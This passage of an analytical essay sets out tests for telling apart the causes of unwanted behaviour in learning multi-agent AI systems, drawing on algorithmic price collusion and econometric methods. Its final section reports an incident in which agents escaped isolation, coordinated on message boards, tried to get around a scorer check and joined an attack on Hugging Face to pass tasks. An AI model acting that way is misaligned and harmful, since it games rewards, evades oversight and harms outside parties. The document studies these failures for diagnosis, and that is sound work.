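Anthropic also removed all direct communication and reports that the agents still colluded, using a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't establish collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge equal prices in a competitive equilibrium. If the prices were well above cost, they might still be an equilibrium, because a seller that undercut the others could lose its advantage as soon as they matched the cut.

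Anthropic presents the pricing game as another case of copies of one model behaving alike. That similarity could explain why prices matched even if no agent would have retaliated against a price cut. To show that earlier play affected the price, the experimenters would have to find that copies with the same instructions settled on different prices in different runs.

### Petrol stations in Germany

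Evidence from real markets can show whether prices rose after firms adopted pricing software, but it rarely shows why. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), covers German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations when both adopted the software, but did not change at stations without local competitors.

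Local monopolies did not benefit from the software, though they should have if it simply helped every station find a more profitable price. The increase therefore seems to depend on how competing stations affect each other.

That still leaves several explanations. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have stopped trying cuts that would have been profitable. Calvano and colleagues note that field studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. Higher margins alone do not establish that algorithms can learn collusive strategies, although Bichler and colleagues take the German result as evidence that they can.

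People can also use algorithms to carry out an agreement they have already made. Bichler and colleagues describe a British investigation into a cartel of online poster sellers that used simple pricing software to coordinate prices on Amazon. Customers would see high prices in either case. To find out what keeps prices high, an investigator would need the software itself, or at least records of how each seller responded to the others' price changes. Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works.

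## Tests that tell the explanations apart

While someone studying petrol prices from outside sees only the prices the software set, engineers who own their agents can also freeze them, restart them and give them new partners. With that access, they can run six tests to distinguish equilibrium selection from a misspecified reward, a coverage failure and incomplete learning. Learning is incomplete when the agents have stopped changing their behaviour but at least one could still do better if it alone changed, as in most of the audited pricing pairs.

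### Scoring the outcome twice

The engineers list the surprising outcome and the outcomes they would have preferred, and compute the agents' reward in each. People who know what the company wants then rank the same outcomes, preferably without having seen the rewards. If their ranking differs from the ranking by reward, the reward is misspecified. In the protocol game, both rankings put all-A above all-B. The reward for completed messages would reverse that order, because it gives 12 for all-B and 8 for all-A.

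The list should include some outcomes in which the agents have not yet settled into an equilibrium, because rewards they receive only before settling can affect which equilibrium they reach. The test can find ranking errors only among outcomes that somebody thought to list.

### Freezing all agents but one

In a deviation test, the engineers freeze every agent but one and look for the strategy that gives the free agent the most reward. They use the agent's own reward because that is what it learns from. They repeat the test for each kind of agent in the population. In the all-B population, the free agent can do no better than stay on B, so its gain from deviating is zero.

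An exact calculation is possible when the game is small. With neural networks, engineers have to train the free agent against its frozen partners, and this training may miss the best strategy. They should repeat the training from several starting points and let the agent explore more than it did originally. A large gain proves that the population is not in equilibrium, but finding no gain is weak evidence of equilibrium unless the search was thorough. Trying one brief deviation is not enough, as the pricing audit showed.

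It also helps to let several agents change strategy together. If two partners on B switch at the same time, each agent's reward rises from 6 to 10. When a group can gain by moving together but no agent can gain by moving alone, the population is in an inferior equilibrium.

### Changing only the history

In a rerun test, engineers keep the code, reward, tasks, number of agents and learning settings fixed. They change only the random seed, the order in which agents meet or the agents' starting strategies, and record where each run ends.

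Such reruns estimate the basin-entry probability, which Shcherbinin and colleagues define as the chance that, after a set number of training steps, the agents have reached a region from which ordinary learning leads to a target equilibrium. A criterion from outside the training, such as payoff dominance or social welfare, determines which equilibria count as targets. The criterion does not affect how the agents learn, so the company's own ranking can be used.

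If every starting share of A is equally likely, a population playing the protocol game ends on B with probability 0.375. Five independent reruns then all miss that outcome with probability 0.625⁵, or 9.5%, and ten miss it with probability 0.9%. Rarer outcomes need many more runs. If the probability of all-B is 0.05, ten reruns miss it 60% of the time. For an outcome of probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n reruns, where 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95:

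| Probability of the outcome | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.375 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

This calculation is for engineers who want to find a bad outcome before release. Engineers investigating a surprise have already seen all-B and want to know whether the same training could have produced something else. If all-B is rare, one or two reruns will probably show an alternative. If all-B has probability 0.99, they need 299 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing an alternative. Even if ten reruns all end on B, an alternative could still occur in about a quarter of runs, at the 95% confidence level.

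Comparing two training methods also takes many runs. Engineers would need about 145 runs of each method, with randomly chosen starts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Shcherbinin and colleagues found in the stag hunt (27.0% against 42.6%).

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. Runs that begin from the same saved agents are not, because they share everything that happened before the save. The earlier population of 100 started with 37 agents on A and had 13 still on A after six rounds. Reruns from that sixth round will almost all end on B, even if small chance differences at the start could have led to either protocol. Engineers can restart from earlier and earlier saves to find out roughly when the outcome became fixed.

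Random reruns also show only the histories that training usually produces. Starting a few populations on all-A would show whether they stay there. Llama 3 populations, for example, never settled on Q from empty records but kept it when they started with it.

Training large models 59 times may cost too much. Smaller populations are cheaper, but chance affects them more, so their outcomes may vary more than the full system's would.

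### Replays, swaps and pushes

In a replay, the engineers reproduce the conditions of deployment in the test setting, such as the line quality, the tasks and the number of partners. With learning switched off, they should run the tested population under the deployment conditions and the deployed population under the original test conditions. If the cause was a coverage failure, behaviour depends on the line, so both populations use A over the fast line and B over the poor one. If the cause was equilibrium selection, behaviour depends on the population, so one population uses A over both lines and the other uses B over both.

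Cross-play pairs agents from different runs, and some pairs should come from runs that ended the same way. In the protocol game, an agent from an all-B run fails with one from an all-A run but still earns 6 with one from another all-B run. If agents from matching runs also fail together, they depend on something narrower than a shared convention, as the pricing agents did. Conventions are hard to see in a game like Hanabi, but engineers can use cross-play to group the runs, since agents that score well together probably share a convention.

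Agents must keep learning throughout a push-and-release test, such as the one with the temporary bonus for A. If the population returns to B after the bonus ends, either B is the only stable outcome or the bonus was too small or too short, so the engineers should repeat the test with a larger or longer bonus.

If learning is switched off, the same procedure tests only how fixed strategies react to a disturbance. A return to the earlier behaviour then proves little, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with pricing agents.

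### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result when only one cause is present, assuming that a misspecified reward leaves a single stable outcome.

| Test | Misspecified reward | Coverage failure | Equilibrium selection | Incomplete learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the outcome twice | Rankings differ | Rankings agree | Rankings agree | Rankings agree |
| Deviation test | No gain | No gain in tested conditions; possible gain in new ones | No gain | At least one agent gains alone |
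| Rerun with a new history | Same outcome | Same outcome under the same conditions | Different outcomes | Often different outcomes |
| Replay deployment conditions | Behaviour also appears in the original conditions | Behaviour appears only in the new conditions | Behaviour depends on the population | Behaviour depends on the population |
| Swap agents between runs | Little loss | Little loss | Loss between runs with different outcomes | Loss possible even between runs with the same outcome |
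| Push and release | Returns | Returns | Stays at the new outcome after a large enough push | May not return, because agents have tried new actions |

Suppose the engineer who found every agent on B runs all six tests. The reward and the company both rank all-A higher, and no single agent gains by switching away from B. Of ten new runs from varied starting shares, six end on A and four on B. The deployed population uses B over every line, its agents earn nothing when paired with agents from the all-A runs, and a temporary bonus moves it to A permanently. Equilibrium selection is the only explanation in the table that fits all these results.

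A faulty reward could produce most of the same results. If the company rewards completed messages, and mismatched agents complete none, all-A and all-B are both equilibria. Reruns can end on either, swaps fail, and a large enough bonus has a lasting effect. Only scoring the outcomes twice would show that the reward is higher for the wrong one.

Incomplete learning can also look like equilibrium selection. Suppose a software update late in training lets agents on B read protocol A, so that a mixed pair now produces 8 units. All-B is no longer an equilibrium, because a single agent that switches to A raises its reward from 6 to 8. But if the agents stopped exploring before the update, those on B still estimate that A earns close to 0. Each population therefore keeps its protocol, and reruns again give different outcomes. The deviation test distinguishes this case from equilibrium selection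 by finding the gain of 2.

A conflict of incentives, such as the one between two agents sharing a data line, can give the same results as equilibrium selection in the scoring test and the deviation test. The data-line game has a single equilibrium, so the agents reach it in every run and return to it after being pushed away from it.

Causes can also combine. Suppose the line develops a fault that no test covered, and agents that are still learning all move to B. When the company repairs the line a week later, they stay on B because all-B is an equilibrium. Replaying the fault reproduces the move to B, which is a sign of a coverage failure, but ending the fault does not reverse the move, which is a sign of equilibrium selection. An engineer who stopped after the replay would wrongly expect the repair to end the behaviour.

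### When nobody can rerun the system

Economists cannot rerun a real market, but they can often observe many separate markets where firms face the same kind of decision. If the markets have settled on different equilibria, economists may be able to tell from the firms' choices.

Suppose a company has thousands of sites with two agents each, and each agent has private reasons for its choice, such as its own workload that day. Each agent independently uses A 90% of the time at sites in one equilibrium and 10% of the time at sites in another. If every site is in the first equilibrium, both agents use A in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of exchanges, and knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the other's. If half the sites are in each equilibrium, an agent uses A 50% of the time overall. Independent choices would then produce two A's in 25% of exchanges, but the actual figure is 41%, the average of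 81% and 1%. The choices are correlated because an agent that uses A is probably at a site where its partner uses A too.

De Paula and Tang (2012) turned this idea into a formal test in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*. The test assumes no particular formula for the players' payoffs and nothing about how they select an equilibrium. For two players, it compares how often both take an action with how often they would if their choices were independent. The difference is positive if the players benefit from matching each other and negative if they benefit from acting differently.

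Some players may behave the same way in every equilibrium. In a three-player example by de Paula and Tang, one player takes an action 6% of the time in each of two equilibria. Of the other two players, one takes it 78% of the time and the other 1%, and they swap these rates between the equilibria. De Paula and Tang therefore test each player separately and adjust for the number of tests.

De Paula and Tang applied the method to data from Andrew Sweeting's 2009 study of commercial breaks on American radio. Listeners may change station to avoid commercials. If all the stations in a town have their breaks at the same time, changing station doesn't help, so stations have a reason to synchronise, and any of several times might do. But listeners can also turn to a CD or the television. Simultaneous breaks may then lose them altogether, and stations do better to alternate. They confirmed Sweeting's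 finding that the incentive to synchronise is stronger during rush hour and in smaller markets, without assuming, as he did, that stations have the same payoffs and behave alike.

An unobserved common cause can produce the same correlation. Suppose half the company's sites have a faulty cable that nobody has recorded, and agents there use B because long messages fail. The choices of agents at the same site are then correlated even if each kind of site has only one equilibrium. The method rules this out by assuming that the agents' private reasons are independent given the observed conditions.

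De Paula and Tang show how to relax that assumption when the same players appear repeatedly and stay in one equilibrium. An analyst can pair the first agent's choice on Monday with the second agent's choice on Tuesday. A disturbance that affected both agents only on Monday cannot make these two choices correlated, but a difference between equilibria still can. The method does not remove a lasting hidden cause, such as a permanently faulty cable, because it affects both days.

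Engineers have an advantage because they can record far more about software agents than economists can about radio stations, including each agent's version, instructions and inputs. But the approach needs many separate groups. De Paula and Tang tried their test for multiple equilibria on simulated data from 1,000 and 3,000 games, whereas a company with one large population has only one history. The test also detects only equilibria that occur in the data, and it assumes that the players are in equilibrium, so its results could be misleading if they are still learning.

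### Is an untried history an untested condition?

A sceptic could reply that 59 reruns are 59 test cases. On this view, a seed or a starting share is a test condition like any other, and the all-B population is a coverage failure because the engineers didn't try the condition that led to it.

Trivedi and colleagues give some support to this view. They define a "train-test-deploy gap" as the systematic difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded to it. They think the kinds of response are predictable, although the details are uncertain. Developers who could have predicted that partners would adapt, but tested only against fixed ones, left something out of their testing.

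Engineers can test a finished population on ten lines and learn how it behaves on each, but they cannot change its training history. A rerun trains a new population, so its result is evidence about what the training procedure tends to produce. Even 59 good reruns do not improve the population already in use.

The appropriate response also depends on the finding. If agents do badly over a poor line, engineers can include poor lines in training so that the agents can learn to switch protocols when they detect one. Training with more seeds does not similarly teach an agent to handle a bad seed, so engineers have to keep a population that turned out well, start training closer to the outcome they want, or change the game so that fewer outcomes are stable.

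The sceptic has a stronger case when engineers control the history. If they configure 40 of 100 agents to start on A, the starting share is a setting they can list and test, and forgetting to test it would be an ordinary coverage failure. When they don't control the history, the relabelling makes the problem harder to find, because two populations can have the same reward and current external conditions but behave differently. An engineer who searches those conditions for the cause won't find it.

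### What each remedy repairs

More test cases can reveal a coverage failure, and training on the failed cases may repair it. More test cases can also expose a misspecified reward if people judge the results instead of relying on the score. For an all-B population, more tests over the same line show only that exchanges keep working.

More reruns show how often training goes wrong, but they fix the problem only if the engineers keep a good result. When 20 agents choose their first protocol by tossing a coin, about 13% of populations end on B. If the company trains three populations and keeps the best, it ends up with an all-B population only about 0.2% of the time. It has to release the population it kept, because a newly trained replacement would again have a 13% chance of ending on B. If the reward is misspecified, choosing the run with the highest score makes matters worse. Under the reward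 for completed messages, the company would pick an all-B population whenever at least one of the three had ended on B.

Correcting the reward fixes a ranking error and can also change the basins of attraction. Under the reward for completed messages, A spreads only if more than 60% of agents start on it, so at least 75% of the same 20-agent populations end on B. The corrected reward lowers the threshold to 37.5% and the failure rate to 13%. This prevents most of the failures in this example, but correcting the ranking further would not prevent the rest.

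None of these remedies deals directly with incomplete learning. To fix that, engineers can make the agents explore more, or calculate a better strategy and train the agents towards it. Fixing it may not give the designers what they want, since pricing agents that discovered profitable price cuts might end up earning less.

### The Hugging Face incident

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents mentioned earlier were supposed to work on their cybersecurity tasks in isolation, but in July 2026 they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

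METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the behaviour to a search for a passing score. The tasks came from a benchmark whose developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's search and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the main message board, more than 90% quickly took part.

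In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that a goal such as strong reward-seeking can be dangerous even if it appears only in certain contexts. When one copy of a model behaves badly in such a context, other copies are likely to follow. In its reasoning, one agent cited "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to others.

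If agents join because others have joined, widespread participation and general refusal might both be stable, so equilibrium selection would be possible. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may mainly have given them a justification. He calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by varying the share of peers that new agents see taking part. If almost all of them join even when nobody else has, a shared tendency explains the behaviour. If the chance of joining rises steeply once enough peers take part, two stable outcomes become plausible.

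METR's findings partly allow the outcome to be scored twice, once against the instructions and once by OpenAI's automatic scorer. The instructions allowed only one method, but METR understands that the scorer would have given full marks for a correct answer obtained in another way. The score therefore ranked outcomes differently from the instructions. But this was an evaluation, so that score does not explain how the agents came to seek rewards so persistently. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants answered after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

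The scorer also matters for the deviation test. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject them. They spent days looking for a way around this check, which, as METR understands it, did not exist. An agent that wanted only to pass could have done so by submitting its answer, so by that measure the group was not in equilibrium. It resembled pricing agents that never try a profitable price cut. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they may have wanted more than to pass their own tasks.

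Something like a partial rerun happened by accident. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system through which agents exchanged messages, which erased an earlier message board. After experiments resumed, agents started one new board on 8 July and another about five hours later. The agent that started the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first. This suggests that message boards were a likely result of the agents' training and conditions, not a rare accident. It is much weaker evidence about the attack, which could still have depended on what particular agents discovered and posted.

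METR could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so it could not run the remaining tests on it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model after the incident either. With access, investigators could restart the group with different early messages, or give agents the same impossible tasks with communication blocked. They could also move agents that had joined into groups that had not, and introduce agents that refused to take part, then remove them and see whether the refusal lasted. Tests on single agents cannot replace these experiments because, as Anderson notes, they do not show how a group would develop. On the present evidence, reward-seeking in a setting that failed to isolate the agents is better supported than equilibrium selection.
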